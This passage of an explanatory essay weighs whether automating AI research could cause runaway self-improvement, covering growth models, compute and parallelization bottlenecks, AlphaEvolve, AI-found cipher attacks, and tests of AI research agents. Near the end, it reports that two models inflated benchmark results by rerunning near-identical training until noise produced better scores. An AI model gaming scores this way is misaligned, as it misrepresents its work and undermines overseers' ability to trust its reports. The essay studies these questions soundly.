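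Thorstad also finds the positive arguments weak. Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person comes from a single moment early in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it doesn't show whether design ability keeps growing in proportion after many rounds. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a model in which intelligence goes to infinity within 18 months, which requires improvement to get easier as the system gets smarter. Bostrom supported this assumption with Moore's law, supposing that a roughly constant research effort had kept computers doubling in capacity. Thorstad points out that the effort had in fact grown greatly, by a factor of 18 according to Bloom and colleagues.

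This is a fair criticism of Bostrom's model, but Jones's equation already assumes that improvement gets harder, and *r* can still be above 1. Thorstad writes that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles, but in a loop the number of researchers compounds too. He is right that AI researchers will also face a shortage of easy ideas, since the shortage doesn't depend on who does the research. However, there may be far more AI researchers than human ones. Thorstad does not present diminishing returns as decisive on their own, and he notes that some defenders of the hypothesis already include them in their models.

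His point about performance depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings, for instance, are logarithms of a player's strength as measured by the odds of winning. Ord observes that a steady rise in ratings is therefore an exponential rise in those odds, and that it is unclear which description is better. This makes the comparison with chess and Go much weaker, but the same problem applies to claims of exponential progress in AI, which also depend on a chosen scale. The choice matters less for whether a curve reaches infinity, because if a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm.

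In *Rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson and a co-author reply to Thorstad and other sceptics. They argue that a weak version of the singularity hypothesis is much easier to defend than the strong one and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also present evidence that strong growth in machine learning is plausible. In the online discussion of the paper, one reader objected to their assumption that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to computing power. The reader argued that copies of one AI have the same training and blind spots, but scientific progress depends on people who disagree. The co-author replied that copies of an imaginary engineer called Ava could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to choose from a shrinking pool of talent.

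Both have a point, and their disagreement is about λ. Estimates of the return to research come from human researchers, who differ from one another, so nobody can use the history of human research to determine λ for copies of an AI. If the copies duplicated each other's work so much that λ fell from 0.6 to 0.3, the loop in the left-hand column of the earlier table would have an *r* of 0.9 and would slow down instead of speeding up.

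Accelerating growth has lasted a very long time at least once. The economist Michael Kremer found that over the last million years, population growth sped up roughly in proportion to the size of the population, though it slowed in the twentieth century. Thorstad's examples are good evidence that any acceleration in AI will end, but they don't settle how far it would go first. A loop could transform research long before it made machines a thousand times as intelligent as people.

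### What decides the course of the loop

Premise 4, that human ideas also limit the work of building the machine researcher, fits Jones's equation, in which people set the pace at first. But people working at a steady pace still raise *A*, and the equation doesn't require research to speed up before AI labour can contribute. If AI does a tenth as much work as the human researchers and λ is 0.6, the loop has started and research goes about 6 percent faster.

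A feedback loop can start under much weaker conditions than it needs to sustain itself. If *r* is below 1, even machines that do research as well as the best scientists bring a burst of progress that gradually slows down. If *r* is above 1, progress keeps accelerating until returns fall or the generation time reaches its minimum. Whether this takes decades or months depends largely on the generation time. Current estimates of *r* are too rough to show whether it is above or below 1. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period cannot settle the question without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, because returns may change later.

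All these calculations measure AI labour in units of human labour, as though an AI system equal to a tenth of a researcher could do a tenth of the work on every task. Real systems are far better at writing code than at choosing experiments, and a laboratory cannot simply add the two abilities together.

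## How much partial automation can speed up research

Suppose that a research project takes 100 days, 50 for writing code and 50 for everything else, and that an AI tool makes the coding ten times faster. The coding now takes 5 days, so the project takes 55 days and research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the tool made coding a million times faster, the project would still take just over 50 days, so no coding tool can make this research more than twice as fast.

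If a tool makes a share *a* of the work go *s* times as fast, the whole job goes 1/(1 − *a* + *a*/*s*) times as fast. As *s* grows, this approaches 1/(1 − *a*). Computer engineers call the formula Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work that gets faster | Speed-up if that share goes 10 times faster | Speed-up if it goes 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
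| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

These numbers are enough to refute the claim that only full automation helps, as long as researchers have a use for the time they save. The claim is tempting because most of the gain comes when automation is nearly complete. With a tool that works 100 times faster, automating the first half of the work only doubles the speed of research, whereas going from 90 to 99 percent raises it from 9 times to 50 times the original.

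### When the remaining work sets a ceiling

The calculation assumes that every project needs the same amount of each kind of work. Researchers can often change the mix. Once code is quick to write, they can try four versions of an idea instead of spending a week deciding which is best. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily they can substitute one kind of work for another. If coding becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to other work, and researchers respond by using half a percent more of it relative to other work, the elasticity is 0.5. If they can't change the mix at all, the elasticity is zero.

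The next table again speeds up half of the tasks, and assumes that researchers then divide their time between tasks in the best way.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up if half the tasks go 10 times faster | Speed-up if they go 1,000 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 5.5 | 500 | none |

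When the elasticity (σ) is below 1, the unautomated tasks cap the speedup at (1 − *a*) to the power −1/(1 − σ). At 1 or above there is no cap, because researchers can make up for a shortage of one kind of work with enough of the other.

Even if the speed-up has a ceiling, researchers may never reach it. With an elasticity of 0.9, the ceiling is a thousandfold speed-up, so over any realistic range research would go much as it would with no ceiling. With an elasticity of 0.5, researchers would be close to the ceiling soon after the tools became good. Automating more tasks also raises the ceiling. At 0.5, automating three-quarters of the tasks instead of half raises it from a fourfold speed-up to a sixteenfold one.

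### A growing share of automated tasks

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol noticed that industries where productivity rises quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those where it rises slowly, such as many services, take up more of it. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) applied this insight to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* and suggested that growth may depend less on what people are good at than on what is essential and hard to improve.

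In their model of research, machines do some of the tasks and people do the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. If machines take over more tasks and automation then stops, the researchers move to the tasks that remain. In this purely assisted speed-up, the level of research rises, but its long-run growth rate stays the same.

Machines could instead take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. A laboratory with 100 researchers and 100 tasks starts with one person on each task. When machines do 50 of the tasks, there are two people on each of the others, and when machines do 90, there are ten. The number of researchers stays the same, but the number working on each remaining task grows exponentially. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5 and plenty of machines, automating 5 percent of the remaining tasks each year has the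 same effect as hiring about 11 percent more researchers each year.

Research therefore grows faster as long as this continues, even though people always have some tasks left. Its growth rate does not keep rising, because Aghion and colleagues take the pace of automation as given. If better AI also sped up automation, the result could be different.

They also found that incomplete automation can produce a mathematical singularity if the elasticity is exactly 1. In this version, better technology raises output, people invest part of the output in machines, and the machines do part of the research that improves technology. In one example, machines do half the tasks in both production and research, and doubling the level of technology makes new technology arrive about 41 percent faster. Growth then becomes infinite at a finite date if the same doubling also raises output by more than about 41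 percent. The economist Philip Trammell found an error in the last step of the published proof and supplied a correct proof.

In the same model, a singularity requires full automation if the elasticity is below 1. Machines do arithmetic about 10¹¹ times as fast as they did during the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. Evidently, arithmetic was not the task holding the economy back, or it stopped being so early on. Even if a superintelligence had unlimited productivity at many tasks, growth would still depend on the others, some of which may face physical limits, as power plants do.

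Ideas may get harder to find partly because each generation of scientists has more to learn before it can contribute. Aghion and colleagues point out that an AI able to take in far more existing knowledge might not have this problem, although it would still have to search the same shrinking stock of undiscovered ideas.

### Doing more kinds of task, or the same tasks more cheaply

Jones's equation counts all researchers in one unit, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible for AI research, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore separates progress in capability (the share of research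 tasks that AI can do at all) from progress in efficiency (how much work AI can do on those tasks with a given amount of computing).

He distinguishes efficiency from capability in an unusual way. If a model gets better at writing a kind of program it could already write, he counts that as a gain in efficiency. Capability rises only when AI becomes able to do a task that previously only people could do.

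The difference matters because neither kind of progress can replace the other. Tadepalli's main assumption is that the elasticity between tasks is 0.61. With that value and a laboratory of 100 human researchers, his formula gives the following amounts of research, relative to what the people would do alone.

| | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AI labour equal to 900 researchers | 4.2 times | 10 times |
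| AI labour equal to 9,000 researchers | 5.4 times | 64 times |

When AI can do only half the tasks, ten times as much AI labour raises output by less than a third, because people have become the bottleneck. Even unlimited AI labour would bring the laboratory to only 5.9 times its original output. Making AI more capable without making it more efficient also has a limit, because each new task spreads the same computers more thinly and output can never exceed the combined labour of people and machines. A laboratory whose computers can do the work of 900 researchers therefore cannot exceed 10 times its original output, even if AI learns to do every task.

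In this model, acceleration is self-sustaining only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. Each time the total research done so far doubles, the work that AI gets out of the same computing must more than double, and so must the ceiling set by the tasks that only people can do.

Neither condition requires AI to take over every task. The share left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, so no machine in the model ever has full human research ability. Yet if both conditions hold, progress accelerates without limit, which directly challenges the weak conclusion of the chicken-and-egg argument.

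Tadepalli then used recent data to check whether the conditions hold. Efficiency had been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07, barely above the required 1. For capability, he used the time horizons measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that the model completes in half its attempts. Since 2023 the horizon of the best models had doubled every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software. He combined these figures with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests and got a return of 3.45.

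There is some reason to doubt the second figure. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work still left to people. At the recent pace, counting growth in computing as well as software, the remaining human work would shrink by about 92 percent a year. That seems much too fast for laboratories where people still choose the problems and judge the results. The estimate also rests on 96 tasks from a test suite, and nobody has a full list of AI research tasks to compare them with. Still, only a large error would change the answer, because the return could be less than a third as large and capability would still grow fast enough.

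Efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the ranges that published evidence supports. The efficiency condition held in 56 percent of them, the capability condition in 85 percent, and both in 49 percent. He warns that the data are too poor to treat 49 percent as the probability of an explosion. Estimates of efficiency growth alone range from about 9 percent a year to more than threefold a year. The low figure comes from a study that found that most historical efficiency gains depend on training at large scale. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else in the calculation.

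The elasticity of 0.61 is also borrowed. Models of AI-driven growth generally use values between 0.5 and 0.67, based on how businesses across whole economies substitute machines for workers. Researchers may find it easier or harder to substitute one research task for another. Tadepalli allowed for values from 0 to 0.83. These are all below 1, so the ceiling remains, and his result depends on it rising fast enough.

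### Automation outside AI research

AI could also speed up its own development indirectly, by helping to improve chips or by making the economy richer. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network in which progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, as in the loop between chips and the software engineers use to design them. The model also has an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of loop together are stronger than the diminishing returns to ideas.

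World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the economic loop as a condition in which each dollar the economy spends on running AI models eventually returns more than a dollar of output. That return can come partly from research on better AI and partly from ordinary products and services.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which software research was fully automated but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors was. It produced a singularity within six years. Earlier growth models that ignored these connections seemed to require far more automation of the wider economy. But the simulation assumes full automation of software research, which is hard to get started according to the chicken-and-egg argument, so it is better evidence about what would follow that automation than about how to reach it. Davidson and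 colleagues also found that a singularity still occurs despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough, which fits Tadepalli's finding about a rising ceiling.

Jones's equation can give a rough estimate of how much partial automation would speed up growth in AI software alone. The estimate assumes that the number of human researchers grows steadily, that computing is fixed, and that the elasticity between human and AI work is 1. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, automating a quarter of the work raises the long-run growth rate of AI technology by 20 percent. Automating half doubles it, and automating 60 percent quadruples it. Above two-thirds, the threshold already worked out for these values, growth keeps accelerating.

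In this example, only about 17 percentage points of automation therefore separate a doubling from an explosion. This shows why a modest initial speed-up is poor evidence that the loop's effect will stay modest, but it is not a forecast, since real elasticities may well be below 1.

### Computing for experiments

The discussion so far has treated research as labour, done by people or machines, but AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If testing rather than thinking is the main limit, premise 1 is wrong, and a machine that produces thousands of brilliant ideas might not help much either, because most of them would be waiting to be tested.

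Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace this computing. They collected estimates of staff, wages, computing and computing prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They then examined how the companies responded as computing got cheaper relative to researchers.

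They got two opposite answers. In the simpler version, which measures computing by the amount of calculation it provides, the elasticity is 2.58. This means that if computing became ten times cheaper relative to researchers, the companies would use about 380 times as much of it per researcher, which suggests that labour and computing replace each other easily.

The other version counts experiments near the size of the company's largest models. If computing becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training runs grow a thousandfold, a full-size experiment costs 100 times as much as before. Companies whose experiments had become more expensive kept spending a growing share of their money on computing, as they would if they could not do without the experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable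 from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They acknowledge that this in effect assumes a constant number of full-size experiments. As a result, once their second version adjusts for training computing, only changes in the number of staff can inform its estimate. The simpler version avoids that problem, but adjusting for training computing completely changed the answer, when it should have made no difference if the simpler version were correct.

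Whitfill and Wu find that if the elasticity is above 1, AI labour can drive an explosion on a fixed stock of computers, provided that ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. If it is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get so much easier to find that even a fixed team of people would make accelerating progress, a condition Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Research can still speed up even if a limit prevents explosive growth. Suppose that labour and computing start out equally important and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Unlimited AI labour would then at most double research effort. With an elasticity of 0.8, the maximum is 16 times. These ceilings are lower than the ones for unautomated tasks because people can move from automated tasks to those that still require human labour, but they cannot provide extra computing power in the same way.

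Those who expect AI to get around the shortage argue that researchers with better ideas need less experimentation. A more skilful researcher can design experiments more carefully, drop unpromising ones before running them, and use small trials to predict full-scale results. Whitfill and Wu include this use of small trials in their model. If results from experiments a thousandth of the size of the largest models carry over reliably, the same computers can run a thousand times as many useful experiments.

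That reply is good if AI keeps getting better at such predictions, but a single improvement would raise the limit once without removing it. Some discoveries also seem to need large experiments, because methods that work in small models may fail in big ones. Training that takes less compute does not necessarily help either. In the version that counts full-size experiments, better algorithms make the largest models and the experiments on them more powerful in the same proportion, so the number of experiments stays the same.

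Tadepalli acknowledges that his model leaves out the computing needed for experiments. His estimates describe how far AI labour could drive an explosion if experiments were not the bottleneck. If they are, laboratories could still speed up research by buying more computers, even without human-level AI, but that would be only an assisted speed-up.

### Dividing the work among many agents

A million AI researchers are useful only if they can find a million useful things to do at once. In Jones's equation, λ accounts for duplicated work but doesn't limit how much adding researchers can speed up research, so enough of them could make any advance in an afternoon. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this cannot be right.

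He gives the example of a factory that makes robots and wants to double its productivity. Today's engineers with today's tools couldn't do it in ten minutes, however many of them there were, because they would have to identify improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times. In AI research, many calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, and researchers need the results of one experiment before they can plan the next. If an advance takes five rounds of experiments and each round takes two weeks, the work takes ten weeks however many agents the laboratory has. More agents might choose better experiments and need only three rounds, but they would still need the results of each round before starting the next.

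A laboratory also can't avoid the problem by trying every possible model at once. Even if each adjustable number in a model were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion of them would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

Trammell adds what he calls parallelization technology to the growth model, meaning anything that helps researchers divide work, do the parts simultaneously and combine the results. Examples include an accurate simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes in parallel, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Progress at any moment depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology.

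Growth after full automation then depends on how fast those means improve. If they keep up with the number of AI researchers, the usual predictions still hold. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

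This makes premise 1 more precise. Trammell thinks that in the past, coordination usually improved quickly enough that a shortage of researchers was the more important limit. So the premise may describe history well but fail once AI labour becomes plentiful. In that case, meeting premise 2 would end the shortage of researchers, but coordination would then limit progress.

AI systems will probably coordinate better than people do, because new copies of a model start with the same knowledge as the old ones, without years of education, and can share code and records of experiments directly. Trammell expects that switching from human to machine researchers could greatly increase the number that can usefully work together. But a one-time increase would not remove the limit on that number, and raising it further is itself a research problem.

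Trammell shares the worry that copies of one AI have the same blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Teams of AIs are currently much less varied than human teams, but he thinks further training could eventually make them more varied, because artificial networks are much easier to change than brains.

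Nobody has good measurements of any of this. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing how much they achieve in a fixed time. Researchers could then see at what group size agents begin to duplicate one another's work, and whether better coordination tools change that size. The time limit matters because over a longer period the easy improvements would run out, and the results would mix that effect with the effect of duplicated work.

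### Data, judgement and the losses along the way

The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert argues on more practical grounds that self-improvement will weaken considerably as it proceeds. His 2025 Interconnects post *State of play of AI progress* responds to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which coding agents develop into research agents and make AI progress first twice and eventually a hundred times as fast. Lambert thinks this could happen only if computing efficiency and the difficulty of writing code were the sole bottlenecks. In his experience, research is much messier, and people look through data, build intuitions and start expensive training runs on a hunch.

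He sees data as the foundation of progress in algorithms. He writes that the basic methods used after a model's main training have changed little, and that improvements come largely from better training examples. While working on a model called Tülu 3, he and his colleagues found that a small set of artificial examples, meant to teach the model to follow instructions, also improved its mathematics and reasoning. He calls this unplanned benefit a lucky find. A system that uses trial and error to raise a single score might never look for such an effect.

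Amdahl's law limits how much partial automation can speed up research. If writing code takes a fifth of the effort, and finding the right data and deciding what to try take the rest, an agent that writes code instantly makes research only 25 percent faster. Lambert adds that AI products now combine a model with search, memory and tools for running code, and he expects any one improvement to make less difference as systems gain more layers.

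However, data may be less of an obstacle than Lambert suggests. The examples in his story were synthetic, and he credits much of the recent progress in this stage of training to clever use of larger models' output. AI can therefore supply some of the data its successors need. Judging which data are good is harder. Lambert thought that language models were not much better than people at choosing between answers, and he doubted that they could supervise qualities as vague as a model's tone.

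Lambert predicted in Interconnects that AI research "will get easier and go faster", with people and machines working together and no autonomous take-off for at least a few years. Such an assisted speed-up would contradict the strong conclusion but support the weak one. He also thought that current progress depended too much on growing supplies of computing power to be a self-sustaining loop.

He thought one sign of this would be a fall in the share of computing that companies use for research rather than for serving customers. If a little more research really produced runaway progress, he reasoned, companies would give research priority. But a company that serves more customers earns more money, which it can use to buy computers for research later. This is the economic loop in the model by Davidson and colleagues, and its early stages could look exactly like a company turning away from research.

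Lambert's central objection was that AI would be good at improvements with a clear score, such as getting more calculation out of a chip, but not at the kind of idea that led someone to try training GPT-3. Later in 2025, Whitfill and Wu cited algorithmic advances by AlphaEvolve that cut the training time of a large language model by 1 percent. AI had contributed to building AI, through the kind of improvement Lambert had expected.

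## Where computing already produces new ideas, and where it does not

AlphaEvolve, the system behind that 1 percent saving, is one of the clearest examples of a machine using computing to produce new ideas. It does not refute premise 3, that no machine yet has human research ability, because it works only on problems that people set up. But premise 3 treats research ability as a single quantity, and machines are better at some kinds of research than others. In 2026, machines found proofs and attacks on ciphers that experts had failed to find for years, while human judges rejected research papers by AI agents. The difference depends largely on how easily people can check the results.

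### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve combines Google's Gemini language models with programs that score their output, as Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) explains. A person gives it a description of the problem, a starting program that usually solves the problem badly, and an evaluator, which is a program that runs any proposed solution and returns a score. The system then repeats four steps, which *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) sets out:

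1. Pick some of the programs stored so far and put them into a prompt.
2. Have a language model suggest changes to the code.
3. Run each changed program and score it with the evaluator.
4. Store the best of the programs that work, and throw away the rest.

The system also keeps some variety among the stored programs, for example by letting several groups evolve separately, so that the search does not settle on one design too early.

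The method can work even if nearly all of the language model's suggestions fail. If one suggestion in 5,000 improves on the best program so far, a laboratory that tests 50,000 a day gets about ten improvements, and nobody has to look at the other 49,990. With twice as many computers, it can test twice as many, though improvements will get rarer as the program gets better. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the evaluator as the test of fitness.

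Lenat's AM also invented things by altering code, but it worked only where small changes to Lisp happened to make mathematical sense. A language model has learned from vast amounts of human code which changes are sensible, which is probably the main reason the same basic method now gets much further.

A result from August 2026 shows what the method can do in mathematics. Multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers by the school method takes *n*³ multiplications. Faster methods have a lower exponent, and nobody knows how low it can go. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) started from an existing program that searched for better upper bounds on this exponent. AlphaEvolve then rewrote the program, and each new version ran for about five hours on one graphics chip to produce a bound. The researchers checked the final bound in exact fractions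 to rule out rounding errors. AlphaEvolve had improved the search method, and the researchers could judge the improvement by a single number, the bound.

A Google DeepMind researcher told VentureBeat that AlphaEvolve had improved the running time of one important kernel, a small routine that a chip runs over and over, by 23 percent, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. The kernel must therefore have taken up only about 5 percent of the training time, and even eliminating its running time would have saved no more than that. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1 percent. Gemini models helped speed up the training of Gemini models, so the feedback loop exists, but in this case it was very weak.

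The method has spread since then. By May 2026, Google was using algorithms from AlphaEvolve across critical parts of its infrastructure, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, so a laboratory doesn't need Google's own software to find algorithms this way.

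AlphaEvolve needs people who can say exactly what they want. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used it spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would steer it towards valid solutions. If someone asks for the shortest delivery route but forgets to require that the van visit every customer, the best-scoring route never leaves the depot. Much of the human work in these projects is closing such gaps.

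### Attacks on ciphers

A digital signature lets a computer check that a message comes from its supposed sender. HAWK, a signature scheme designed to stay secure against quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

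HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could use it for an attack, but they did not know whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. The model found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected computation needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended.

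The Anthropic researcher who worked on the attack knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Most of the human input was project management, such as advice on keeping track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked on the problem together. One dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work.

For Anthropic's other main result, the model needed less help but more encouragement. AES is the most widely used cipher of its type, and cryptographers often study weakened versions of it. The model made the best existing attack 200 to 800 times faster on a version with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. In its first runs it had given up, reporting that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher. A researcher replied that models tend to think such problems are impossible and so don't try. Later messages told it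 not to switch to another cipher or look for "low hanging fruit". Three days after the last of these messages, it found the key idea. The researcher judged that the problem was worth several days of work, but contributed no cryptography.

The model found the AES attack in a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month gaining confidence that the method was correct. They couldn't test the attack by running it, because it would need far too much data. The HAWK attack is easier to check, since anyone can run it and see whether it recovers a key. Anthropic expects that people who study and validate results may become the bottleneck in academic cryptography.

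The Hacker News (2026) reports more successes on a benchmark of 191 code-breaking tasks, where five models each broke between 65 and 86 percent of the easier schemes and between six and twelve schemes at full strength.

### Proofs

In mathematics, software can do much of the checking. Lean is a language for writing proofs so that a computer can verify every step. It helped settle the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing problem in quantum computing theory.

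The conjecture concerns how much of its input a computer has to read. Suppose a quantum computer can answer a yes-or-no question about a very long string of bits after reading 100 of them. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can answer correctly for most inputs after reading some fixed power of 100, perhaps a million bits, which is far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰. Human experts had tried to prove it. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein retracted a proof after a colleague found an apparently fatal flaw in one step.

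In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, its research system, running an Anthropic model that is not public, found the proof on the third day of a run. People had posed the question and built the system. Aaronson's November post *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* says that experts have also read and understood the proof, which Lean has certified.

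Progress in this field has been fast. In September 2025, Aaronson wrote that AI could help an expert get unstuck but almost certainly could not write a whole research paper that was correct and good (quoted in Willison, 2025). Eleven months later, Aaronson (2026) noted that an internal OpenAI model had solved ten more significant open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

AlphaEvolve's results are the kind of clearly scored improvement that Lambert expected from AI, but the proof and the HAWK attack are not. Lean can confirm that a finished proof is correct, but it gives no score for progress toward one, and there is no score for progress toward finding a symmetry in a lattice either. The models had to decide for themselves which lines of thought were promising. A reliable final check still helps a great deal, because a system can try many approaches and discard the ones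 that fail.

### Ideas before and after anyone tries them

Most research ideas come with no such check, so people have to judge them by reading them or carrying them out. Chenglei Si of Stanford University led a study that used the first method, then another that used the second.

In the first study, published in 2024, more than 100 researchers in natural language processing wrote or reviewed ideas. According to a summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), an AI agent looked up related papers, wrote 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The 79 reviewers did not know which ideas came from the agent, and rated its ideas as significantly more novel than the human experts'.

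Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested whether the ideas worked. They gave 43 researchers one idea each, chosen at random from that researcher's preferred topics. Nineteen ideas came from experts and 24 from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the core method. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of 10 for the same 43 ideas.

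| | Experts' ideas, before | Machine's ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Machine's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

Scores for the machine's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on every measure. The machine's ideas also had lower final scores, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. Si and colleagues found that an idea's scores before and after the work were only weakly linked in most cases. Among the machine's ideas, the ones that had most excited reviewers tended to do somewhat worse.

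The way the agent selected ideas may explain part of the drop. A system that writes thousands of ideas and keeps the ones that look best tends to keep ideas that look better than they are. People have the same problem when they choose among their own ideas, but they choose from far fewer.

Premise 1 counts an idea only if it proves useful, and only the second study measured that. By that standard, a 2024 model was probably somewhat worse than the experts. Testing ideas this way is also expensive. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, $20 an hour and a $600 bonus, the average project cost about $2,700 in wages, plus computing. When ideas are nearly free and each test costs that much, progress depends mainly on knowing which ideas to test.

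### Inventing a training method

Newer models have been tried as AI researchers, including on tasks with a measurable result. In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026), the AI company Prime Intellect tested agents built on 18 models, using a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agents had no internet access and started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600. The best agent, running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, got to 2,726 steps in just under nine days, closing 82 percent of the gap between the starting recipe and the human record.

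None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Almost every model found the same winning ideas, all similar to ones already in the research literature. The better models did better mainly because they experimented more carefully, such as by repeating borderline tests and retrying ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe. This overlap in ideas gives some support to the worry that a large population of AI researchers would duplicate its own work. However, the contest may reward a small set of known tricks, and Prime Intellect could not tell whether the lack of novelty came from the contest or from the models.

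In a more direct test of invention, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time each and asked each for a new way to improve a language model after its main training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for that lowers the figure to 15 percent. Even this small gain seems to have come from existing methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

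Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Prime Intellect had seen similar tricks in earlier experiments, so it required each claimed record to succeed on average over eight runs with fixed random settings. Epoch's researchers had to find the problem by reading the work. A score is therefore useful only if it is quick to compute and hard to game. AlphaEvolve works best with an evaluator that can test thousands of programs, whereas a training run is slow and its result depends partly on luck.

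GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training, still did not match its result. Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding the human method. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Knowing the idea was not enough, so in this case execution also held the models back.

This test has two limitations. First, the human method is a published success. Most human attempts to invent a training method also fail, but hardly anyone publishes the failures. A fairer comparison would give human teams the same brief and the same computing power. Second, according to a study by researchers at Princeton University and elsewhere, Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, although the model still led Prime Intellect's contest.

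### Six days on an open question

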